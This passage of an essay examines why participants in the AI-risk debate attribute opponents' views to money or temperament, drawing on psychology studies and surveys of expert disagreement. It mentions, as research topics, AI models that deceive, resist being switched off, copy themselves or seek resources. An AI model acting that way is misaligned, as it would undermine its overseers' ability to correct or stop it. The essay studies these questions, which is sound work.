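*EA survey personality traits in the EA community* found that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, tended to be low in neuroticism. Many of them work on AI risk, so if anxiety attracted people to the subject, the movement should contain a lot of anxious people. Anxious people may never have joined, or may have joined and left, and the researchers would have needed to measure the same people over several years to tell which. The result also doesn't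 show whether the members most worried about AI are more anxious than the rest.

### What causes what

If a future study finds that anxious experts give higher estimates of the risk, that finding could have at least four explanations.

Anxiety might produce the belief. Nobody has statistics on human extinction, so people start from a general sense of how often terrible things happen, and an anxious person may start with a higher estimate. The belief might instead produce the anxiety, as it would in someone who learned that her house stood on an old minefield. But it doesn't always do so. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that beliefs about the end of the world can help people cope.

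A third factor might shape both people's temperament and their views on AI. One candidate is competence with AI, which predicted favourable views of AI as strongly as personality did in research described in PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*. Another is dystopian science fiction, which *Attitudes towards AI* lists among the known predictors of negative attitudes and which might also make people more fearful in general. Similarly, part of the link between risk-taking and support for AI may come from some other difference between the sexes, because men in Jones's survey supported AI more than women did, by 0.67 points, and men also tend to describe themselves as more willing to take risks.

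Finally, anxiety might lead people to look harder for danger and find evidence that calmer people miss. In that case, it would be wrong to call their view distorted.

Studies that follow people over time could help to decide between these accounts:

| Account | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Anxiety produces the belief | Anxious people raise their estimates more than calm people who have seen the same evidence |
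| The belief produces anxiety | People become more anxious after they raise their estimates |
| A third factor produces both | The link disappears among people who are alike in that factor |
| Anxious people notice more | Anxious people know more about the dangers and forecast them at least as accurately |

Suppose researchers recruit students who have read nothing about AI risk. The anxious and the calm students both put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% on average. Two years later the anxious students' average has risen to 9% and the calm students' to 6%. The anxiety came before the difference in estimates, so the difference did not cause the anxiety. But the anxious students may have exaggerated what they read, or they may have read more.

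To find out, the researchers could ask both groups to forecast dangers whose outcomes can be checked. Suppose they list 20 kinds of AI accident that might happen in the coming year, and 5 of them do. If the calm students expected 3 and the anxious students expected 5, the anxious students judged the danger better. If the anxious students expected 12, they exaggerated it. Their record would still be little direct evidence about extinction, but it would be far better evidence of a bias than the fact that they worry a lot.

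An experiment could go further by offering a randomly chosen half of a group of anxious volunteers treatment for their anxiety. If the treated half lowered their estimates without learning anything new about AI, anxiety had probably been raising them. The lower estimates could still be the mistaken ones.

### Why temperament is weaker grounds for doubt than money

Anyone can check whether an executive owns shares without asking what he thinks about AI, but critics usually infer a person's temperament from the very opinion they want to explain. Scott Alexander objected that such an explanation may only restate the opinion. Anxiety is also a poor guess at why someone holds a view on AI, because the two are only weakly correlated among the public.

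Alexander's complaint that critics can find a bias behind any opinion also applies to explanations by temperament. Critics can call a worried researcher neurotic and a calm one in denial. They can call an accelerationist founder reckless if he accepts the danger, or too frightened to think about it if he doesn't. Critics stretch financial explanations in much the same way, but a critic who cites someone's shares can at least say which opinion would raise the share price.

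Fear can also be a reasonable response to the facts. Philosophers call fear fitting when its object really is dangerous. A passenger's panic on an ordinary flight is not fitting, and we know this because airlines have excellent safety records. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than people. Whether Clark's fear is appropriate, as the title of his talk claims, depends on how dangerous those systems will be. Critics who call his fear irrational have assumed an answer to that question, as have campaigners who think that anyone who isn't afraid must have failed to understand the problem.

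Fear can be a fitting response to a danger and still be too strong or lead to bad decisions. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and can no longer work or sleep would be better off calmer, but her estimate might still be right.

In one respect temperament is a more serious problem than financial interest. An executive can sell his shares, and researchers can then see whether his opinion changes, but an anxious person can't remove his anxiety for a similar test. Temperament may also affect a person's judgment on every subject, however, so a careful critic can look for its effects in past predictions. If a colleague predicted disaster for ten projects and nine went well, or an investor was confident about ten start-ups and nine failed, listeners have reason to give less weight to that person's next prediction.

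### Tolerance for risk

Two people can agree about every probability and still reasonably disagree about what to do. Suppose a brother and sister each expect to live for 40 more years. They can gamble on a new technology that will either give them 80 more years or kill them at once, and both think the chance of death is 40%.

The sister values every year equally. The gamble gives her an average of 0.6 × 80 = 48 years, which is better than 40, so she accepts. She would accept any chance of death below 50%. Her brother cares more about the years he already expects than about extra ones. If the value he places on a life is proportional to the square root of its length, he should accept only when:

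*(1 − p) × √80 > √40*

Here *p* is the chance of death, and it has to be below about 29%. He refuses. Neither is mistaken about the technology, and more evidence that the chance is 40% would not change his mind.

So a taste for risk can legitimately be part of why someone wants AI developed quickly, and caution can be part of why someone else wants a pause. Temperament leads to error when it changes a person's estimate of the risk. If the sister said the chance of death was only 10% because she was eager to gamble, her brother could fairly object.

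Unlike this gamble, AI is a risk nobody can take alone. Musk can choose to accept a bad outcome in return for seeing it happen, but his curiosity gives other people no reason to accept the same risk. His remark therefore does little to discredit what he says about probabilities, but it is a better argument against letting him decide for everyone. A very cautious person who could stop the technology would also be deciding for others, including patients who would gladly take the chance.

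Surveys could separate the two questions by asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is and how likely it would have to be before they would want development to stop. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* took a similar approach to extinction from any cause, in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and respondents also said how high the chance would need to be to change the priority given to preventing it. Researchers could ask both questions about AI and measure respondents' temperaments to see whether anxious people expect more danger, tolerate less of it, or both.

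## Why people suspect their opponents' motives, and how listeners respond

The evidence linking people's views on AI to their money or temperament is mostly weak, yet every side keeps accusing the others of such motives. Psychologists have studied why these accusations are convincing, mostly in disputes about politics and war. They have also studied how questioning a speaker's motives changes the way listeners judge the speaker's claim.

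### Naive realism and the bias blind spot

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term naive realism for people's assumption that they see the world as it is. Someone who assumes this expects other reasonable people to agree once they have the same facts. If an opponent has the facts and still disagrees, the naive realist concludes that the opponent is unreasonable or biased. An AI safety researcher may think this about an engineer who has read the same experiments on deceptive models and isn't worried, and the engineer may think the same about the researcher.

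In 1977 Ross, David Greene and Pamela House tested part of this idea by asking students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed thought 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought only 33% would. Both groups drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who made the opposite choice. People can reasonably treat their own choice as a hint about what others would do, but it is only one person's choice. Because the students were deciding what to do, not what to believe, the experiment is only indirect evidence about how people explain disagreements over facts.

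People also see bias more easily in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Ross (2002) asked students to compare themselves with their classmates, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that people tend to overrate themselves. Of the students who had rated themselves better than average, 63% still said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

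Doctors are similarly quicker to see the influence of money on others than on themselves. In 2001 Michael Steinman and his colleagues surveyed 105 doctors in training about promotions by drug companies. While 61% said the promotions did not affect their own prescribing, only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected.

Pronin argues that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, where they find reasons, but judge other people from the outside. An engineer with shares in an AI company remembers the arguments that persuaded her, but sees a campaigner as someone whose salary depends on donors. The campaigner likewise remembers his own arguments but notices her shares. Both may be right about each other, because a person can have reasons and still be biased.

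### The hostile media effect

Partisans often think that news coverage favours the other side. Scott Alexander used this tendency in his case against bias arguments. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers television coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre. Each group thought the programmes and the people who made them were biased against its side.

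The two groups even disagreed about what they had watched. According to History News Network, 144 people saw six news segments. Pro-Arab viewers reported 42 favourable references to Israel for every 26 unfavourable ones, while pro-Israeli viewers reported 16 favourable for every 57 unfavourable. Ross told the Washington Post that the partisans who knew most about the conflict were the most likely to see bias against their side.

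The coverage does not seem to have been strong propaganda for either side. In a later study described in *Hostile Media Perceptions* (2002), Perloff showed the footage to students who supported neither side, and it did not change their attitudes to Israel or the Palestine Liberation Organization. Other researchers found only weak and inconsistent evidence of the hostile media effect in coverage of abortion, so the effect is not equally strong in every dispute.

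If the effect does extend to AI, a fair article about the risks would seem alarmist to an accelerationist and complacent to a campaigner. Each would then try to explain a slant that the article did not have. The accelerationist might decide that the journalist was using fear to attract readers, and the campaigner that the newspaper depends on technology companies for advertising.

### Overestimating self-interest

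When people look for a motive, they tend to choose self-interest. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner studied this in 1998 by asking students about giving blood. Experimental History's *startling differences between humans* reports that 63% of participants said they would give blood for nothing and 73% said they would for $15, which was not a statistically significant difference. Participants estimated that only 32% of their peers would give blood for nothing and 62% would for $15. They therefore expected the money to raise the share of donors by 30 percentage points, while it raised the share who said they would donate by 10.

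Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated this study with about 800 Americans and about 800 people in Britain. Both samples overestimated the effect of payment, by 0.59 and 0.57 standard deviations respectively. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary.) The researchers also repeated a study of smoking policy, which is closer to the dispute about AI because it concerns opinions. People overestimated how much being a smoker affects someone's views on smoking rules, by 0.75 standard deviations in one country and 0.84 in the other, which was more than for blood donation.

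A good objection to the blood study is that only about 3% of people give blood, so the 63% who said they would do it for free were overestimating their own generosity. A commenter on Experimental History suggests that people may be right about others and wrong about themselves. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found something similar in 2000 when they studied a charity sale of daffodils. Of the students, 83% predicted they would buy a flower, and they expected 56% of their peers to buy one. Only 43% did. Someone who suspects an AI executive of caring about money may therefore be right, and their only mistake may be thinking they wouldn't care about it themselves.

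People can also be too cynical about others. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* describes a study in which 285 managers estimated what percentage of people would lie in a die-rolling game. They predicted 55%, which was about 25 percentage points too high.

The belief that people are selfish may produce some of its own evidence. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that Western cultures expect people to pursue their own interests, which leads people to talk as though they care more about money than they do. Someone who joins an AI company because she hopes to cure her father's disease may tell her friends she took the job for the salary, because nobody will ask her to defend that. A critic who later finds the remark will think he has discovered her real motive.

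Critics can also be harder on people with mixed motives than on people who are openly selfish. In an experiment by George Newman and Daylian Cain, participants thought worse of a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to win a woman's affection than of one who took a job in a coffee shop for the same reason. *Tainted altruism* reports a successful repeat of two of their other experiments, with 501 people. This effect might explain some of the hostility towards Anthropic, which says it was founded to make AI safe and also makes a great deal of money. Nvidia sells chips without claiming to protect humanity, so nobody can accuse it of betraying that mission. But Anthropic's critics also have more specific complaints, such as that it dropped a promise to pause, and pointing out that people dislike mixed motives does not answer them.

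### Love and hatred

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) randomly assigned 285 Democrats and Republicans to rate either their own party's motives in conflict or the other party's, on a scale from 1 to 7. People thought their own party acted more from love of its members (4.47) than from hatred of its opponents (3.63), and that the other party acted more from hatred (4.56) than from love (3.53).

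Israelis gave similar answers about why each side supported violence across the border with Gaza. Palestinians also said that Israelis acted mainly from hatred, but rated love and hatred almost equally as motives for their own side. Waytz and colleagues call the general pattern motive attribution asymmetry. They use "bias" to mean only a tendency, so they do not claim that every judgement was mistaken.

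In another experiment, some of the 331 Democrats and Republicans who took part could win a $12 bonus for judging the other party's motives accurately. Without the offer, people rated hatred as the other party's motive at 5.27 and love at 3.89. With it, they rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. The offer also made people somewhat more optimistic about reaching agreement, but it did not significantly increase their willingness to negotiate.

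The reversal suggests that partisans can work out how their opponents see themselves if they have a reason to try, but not that the opponents' description is true. The researchers had told all participants that their answers would be compared with the other party's, so participants probably took "accurate" to mean what their opponents would say about themselves. People tend to describe their own motives generously.

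People arguing about AI usually accuse their opponents of greed or fear rather than hatred, but these accusations can be just as lopsided. A campaigner might say that she warns about AI because she loves her children and that investors oppose her for money, while an investor might say that he wants to cure diseases and that the campaigner wants attention. Researchers could test whether paying for accuracy has the same effect here by asking campaigners and investors to predict each other's anonymous answers about why they do their work.

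### Feeling threatened

The dispute about AI is unusual because one side thinks the other might get everyone killed. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, examined whether people who feel more threatened by the other side also judge their opponents' motives more harshly. In the study, 635 Democrats and Republicans responded to 24 statements, such as that the other party "holds too many positions of power". They then rated one party's motives, and the researchers subtracted the score for hatred from the score for love.

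Among people who rated the other party, each additional standard deviation of perceived threat went with a score 1.17 points lower. Among people who rated their own party, perceived threat made almost no difference. The same pattern appeared in a second study of 641 people. When 500 of them answered again three months later, those who had felt more threatened the first time still judged the other party more harshly. Which party people supported made no difference.

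This suggests that people who expect AI to cause extinction will be especially ready to think badly of those who build it. Accelerationists may feel threatened too, if they believe a pause would let patients die or leave China with the most powerful technology. But Hughes and Stewart did not manipulate how threatened people felt, so their study cannot show that the threat caused the harsh judgements. Someone who already thinks her opponents are full of hatred has good reason to feel threatened by them. The statements were also about political parties, whereas someone may fear AI without thinking that its developers mean harm. Evan Hubinger, for example, takes the risk of extinction seriously and still thinks well of his employer, Anthropic.

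A harsh judgement of an opponent's motives can also be correct. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, studied sports fans and supporters of political parties and found that hostility to the other group can be a real motive. How much it matters depends partly on how strong the enmity is and whether the groups disagree about morality. Some people who argue about AI seem to feel strong enmity towards the other side and to disagree with it about morality.

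### How much an accusation lowers support

An accusation about motives can make people doubt a claim even when nobody has found anything wrong with it. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues tested this with 439 students in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018). Each student read 24 scientific claims, 12 of them included to disguise the study's purpose. The other 12 were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion about them. One of these was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

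Six of these 12 critical claims appeared alone. The other six each came with a sentence that attacked the research, the scientist or both. For the foot powder, one version said the study had no control group of people who did not use the powder. Another said the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years. Students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and the researchers compared the ratings of claims that included an attack with the average rating of the same claim alone. They then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults.

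The table gives the size of the fall in support, in standard deviations.

| What participants learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist had made up data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist had made up data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |
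| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The effects of the first four attacks did not differ significantly in either experiment, and neither of the last two attacks had a significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had wrongly expected a flaw in the research to matter more than a conflict of interest.

The participants' reaction may have been reasonable. They could not look up the research, so they had to rely on the scientist, and a consultant's fee is a reason to rely on him less. But a study without a control group gives almost no support to a claim about cancer, while a paid consultant's study may still be sound. In the Cochrane review, studies sponsored by manufacturers were only modestly more likely to report favourable results. By that standard, participants reacted too strongly to the conflict of interest or too weakly to the missing control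 group.

Participants may also have had little confidence to lose. For one claim that the researchers mention, the average rating without an attack was 3.03, only slightly on the favourable side of the midpoint of 3.5. A fall in confidence of 0.6 would leave people close to having no opinion. If the other claims were similar, both the flaw and the conflict may have returned participants to what they thought before hearing from the scientist. That would be about the right response to the flaw, but responding to the conflict this way would mean giving a paid consultant's research no weight at all.

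The participants' indifference to sloppiness is harder to defend, because a careless scientist can be just as wrong as a corrupt one. They responded to attacks on honesty but hardly at all to attacks on competence. A critic who wanted to discredit an AI company's safety test would therefore do well to mention who paid for it, since finding a flaw would take much more work and might have no more effect. The same would be true of a company trying to discredit a charity's report. But people who follow the AI debate, unlike the participants, already have opinions and may respond only to accusations against the other side.

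Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues (2012) studied people better able to judge research, giving 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding. The doctors preferred drugs from the better trials. But the odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. They discounted company-funded trials whether the methods were good or bad. Some discount is reasonable even for a good trial, because doctors cannot tell from a summary whether the company left other trials unpublished.

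### What disclosure does

Making speakers disclose their interests, an obvious remedy for suspicion, can make their advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005. They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

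Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 when their interest was secret and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. Cain and colleagues think disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice and felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

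Estimators did discount the advice more after the disclosure, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their estimates averaged about $18 with the disclosure and about $17 without it. This seems to conflict with the strong reaction in Barnes and colleagues' experiments. One difference is that the estimators had to choose a number. Once an adviser has said $24, it is hard to work out what he would have said if he had been honest.

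An investor who starts a speech by saying he owns AI shares might likewise feel free to leave out the dangers of AI, and a campaigner who mentions her donors might leave out the benefits, since the audience knows whose side they are on. But public debate gives them more reason to be careful than the advisers had, because opponents can check what they say and bring it up later.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on listeners to follow advice. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people sometimes become more likely to follow advice after the adviser discloses a conflict, even though they trust it less. Refusing would look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when people could decide in private or heard about the conflict from somebody else. It probably affects an official meeting an AI executive in person more than someone reading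 the executive's essay at home.

Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In later experiments, Sah and Loewenstein found that some advisers turned down conflicts of interest so they would have nothing to disclose. Dan Hendrycks similarly gave up his shares in Gray Swan after journalists reported on them. Founders cannot so easily give up their companies, and charities need donors, so for many people in the dispute disclosure is the only option.

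### Accusation and counter-accusation

In 2008 Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin described how each side's suspicion of bias can increase the other's and make a disagreement worse. In their experiments, people thought those who disagreed with them were biased, and so dealt with them more aggressively. People who behaved aggressively then seemed biased to others, who became less willing to cooperate with them.

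The dispute over Jack Clark's talk went the same way. Clark, David Sacks and Zvi Mowshowitz each questioned their opponents' motives in turn. After Mowshowitz's reply, the dispute was mostly about these suspicions, and a newcomer could have learned very little about AI from it.

An accusation about motives is hard to answer. If a founder accused of greed says nothing, he seems to have no defence. If he admits that money matters to him, he has confessed, and if he denies it, critics can reply that a dishonest man would say the same. They are right that the denial is weak evidence of honesty, since honest and dishonest people would both make it, but some go further and treat it as a sign of guilt.

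Suppose a critic thinks there is a 40% chance that the founder is insincere, and is 90% sure that he will deny it. The critic's present estimate has to equal the average of what he would think after each possible response, weighted by how likely that response is:

*40% = 0.9 × estimate after a denial + 0.1 × estimate after any other response*

A denial can therefore raise the critic's estimate to at most 44%, and only if any other response would convince him that the founder is completely sincere. If he would count every possible response as further evidence of guilt, he is reasoning badly, because he could have raised his estimate before the founder spoke.

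A denial may still do harm. In 1981 Daniel Wegner and his colleagues showed people newspaper headlines about political candidates. A headline that asked whether a candidate had links to the Mafia did almost as much damage as one that asserted the links. Even a headline that denied them left readers with a slightly worse impression of the candidate than a neutral headline did. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said his warning was not a marketing stunt, he may have introduced some readers to that suspicion.

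Organisations can get into the same cycle as individuals. OpenAI's subpoenas gave the non-profits that received them another reason to distrust the company. Anyone who already suspected a campaign by Elon Musk could then have seen the non-profits' complaints as part of it. Joshua Achiam's objection was harder to dismiss in this way because he worked for OpenAI.

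## The disagreements that motive explanations leave unexamined

Even a correct accusation about motives brings two people no closer to agreement. To make progress, they would need to find a crux, which is a question on which a different answer would change a person's position.

### How the search for a crux stops

Suppose Nadia wants governments to impose a one-year pause on companies training more powerful AI models. Victor, who owns shares in an AI company, opposes the pause. He calls her anxious, and she calls him greedy.

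Nadia had said that nobody knows how to keep a much more powerful model under control. Victor could have asked what would convince her that somebody does. Once he has attributed her claim to anxiety, he thinks he knows why she makes it, and he stops asking whether it is true. Nadia does the same when Victor says that a pause would lead to deaths. Each has explained why the other makes a claim, so both feel that they have answered it.

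Their accusations also blur factual and moral disagreements. When Nadia calls Victor "greedy", she might mean that his shares make him underestimate the danger, or that he sees the danger as clearly as she does but cares less about the people it threatens. Experiments on AI systems could help settle the first complaint but not the second. When Victor calls Nadia "anxious", he might mean that she overestimates the chance of a catastrophe, or that she refuses to accept a small chance of one that he would accept.

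One opponent of a pause may think dangerous AI is fifty years away, another may think engineers could always switch it off, and a third may expect China to ignore the pause. If Nadia decides that everyone who opposes a pause is protecting an investment, she will expect one reply to work on all of them. But an experiment in which a model resisted being switched off would matter a great deal to the second opponent and hardly at all to the third. Supporters of a pause differ as well. Some expect extinction, while others want time for the law to catch up with AI's effects on jobs.

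### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked AI experts what they believed instead of guessing at their motives. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers formed two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

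Many people do not fit neatly into either cluster. Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve research.

Field also compared respondents' answers by employer. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

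| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

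Industry staff averaged only 0.3 points higher than academics on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. They were slightly less dismissive than academics about turning AI off and about how far away AGI is, and were the group least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. If salaries and shares made people dismiss the danger, industry staff should be much more dismissive than academics, who usually have less to gain from AI companies' success.

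None of these differences between industry and academia is reliable. The averages come from only 7 safety researchers and 14 industry staff, and in groups that small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about a third of a point between industry staff and academics. The response rate was also low, and if the most dismissive engineers didn't respond, the true gap between industry and academia could be larger. The survey therefore can't rule out an explanation by career, but it gives little support for one.

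The 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers is too large to be due to chance. But most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, which also funded the survey, and people who apply for such a fellowship are probably already worried about AI. Selection could explain the gap as well as any effect of their jobs could.

The table is more useful as a guide to what these groups should discuss. Safety researchers were more likely than the others to think that existing methods can produce AGI. Whether they can is a technical question about machine learning, and someone who changed their mind about it would have good reason to reconsider how urgent the danger is.

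Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety, and writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and the other 63% had at most heard of it. So more than 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but most knew very little about it, even though it is a central idea in the field.

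Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of the experts who knew that subject well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

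Learning about these ideas may have worried people, or they may have sought the ideas out because they were already worried. Field tried to change opinions by giving each expert a short text to read, chosen at random from four. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted too little to show that any of the texts had an effect. Reading one short text is a weak test of the theory that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments, but the result does not support it.

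Telling a sceptic that he would agree if he had read more is politer than calling him greedy, but it also explains why he disagrees without answering his argument. A sceptic could say much the same of safety researchers, because those in the survey knew less than the other respondents about some standard ideas in machine learning.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Critics suggested that the two groups had not engaged with each other for long enough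 or had not understood each other.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 people concerned about AI were mainly safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the participants.

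The participants read, argued on a private forum and made forecasts for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because the sceptics' arguments had persuaded them.

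Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched the opponents' own. Both groups reported, for example, that sceptics think killing everyone would be very hard. But the sceptics' account of the concerned group left out at least one argument, that survival requires many things to go right, which came first on the concerned group's own list. A reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the omission.

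Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts about the 33 most promising. The researchers wanted questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates as much as possible on average. An event that would greatly change someone's estimate is a poor crux by this standard if it is very unlikely to happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly good one. A concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain reassuring event at 20%. If the event happens, her estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%.

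One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Most sceptics were unpersuaded by theoretical arguments for the danger but would take such a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be less worried if years of progress went by without one.

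Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The question was one of the best that 22 people could find in two months, and its answer would remove only about 5% of the pair's disagreement.

The participants may have missed better questions, but the sceptics could not have expected any question to change their own estimates much. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because their possible future estimates must average out to the present one. A small expected change is therefore not a sign of stubbornness.

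Some popular topics, including AI's economic effects over the next few years, were weak cruxes. The two groups also needed different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. A concerned researcher who tries to persuade a sceptic with the evidence that would change her own mind may not address the questions that matter to him.

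Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed people at almost all economically relevant mental work. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

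The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. Both groups can cite real history, and a person could hold either starting point without a financial motive.

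Some sceptics took the risk seriously. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A campaigner who accused this person of indifference would have been attacking someone who might support the same policies.

A commenter on the institute's summary attributed the concerned group's views to its motives. He pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving to a forecast of 2% or 3%. He also argued, without appealing to motives, that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another commenter had already suggested that people who predict a break with the past need a longer argument than people who expect more of the same. Researchers could test the claim about complicated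 arguments by checking whether old forecasts that relied on more steps were less accurate.

The project had only 22 participants, chosen partly because they communicated well, and their forecasts date from 2023. But failing to convert an opponent is normal in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One scholar said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds.

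### Finding cruxes without the opponents' help

Adversarial collaborations need opponents who are willing to spend weeks together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) instead look for cruxes in what people have already said in public. In the September 2026 version, language models extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. The models divide each argument into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, then compare optimists' arguments with pessimists'.

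The researchers are most interested in root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. About 40% of the root disagreements on existential risk concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, and only 11% values.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy have both attributed opponents' views to their motives, but on a podcast they both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. LeCun thought people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy answered that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

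The same method finds more disagreement about values in debates over AI's effects on human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda argued that AI companions can relieve loneliness, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said that real human contact is preferable. Huberman did not dispute that AI companions can make people feel less lonely, so a better study of loneliness would not settle their disagreement. The optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about relationships were compatible in about three-quarters of pairs, whereas those about existential risk contradicted each other in 82% of pairs.

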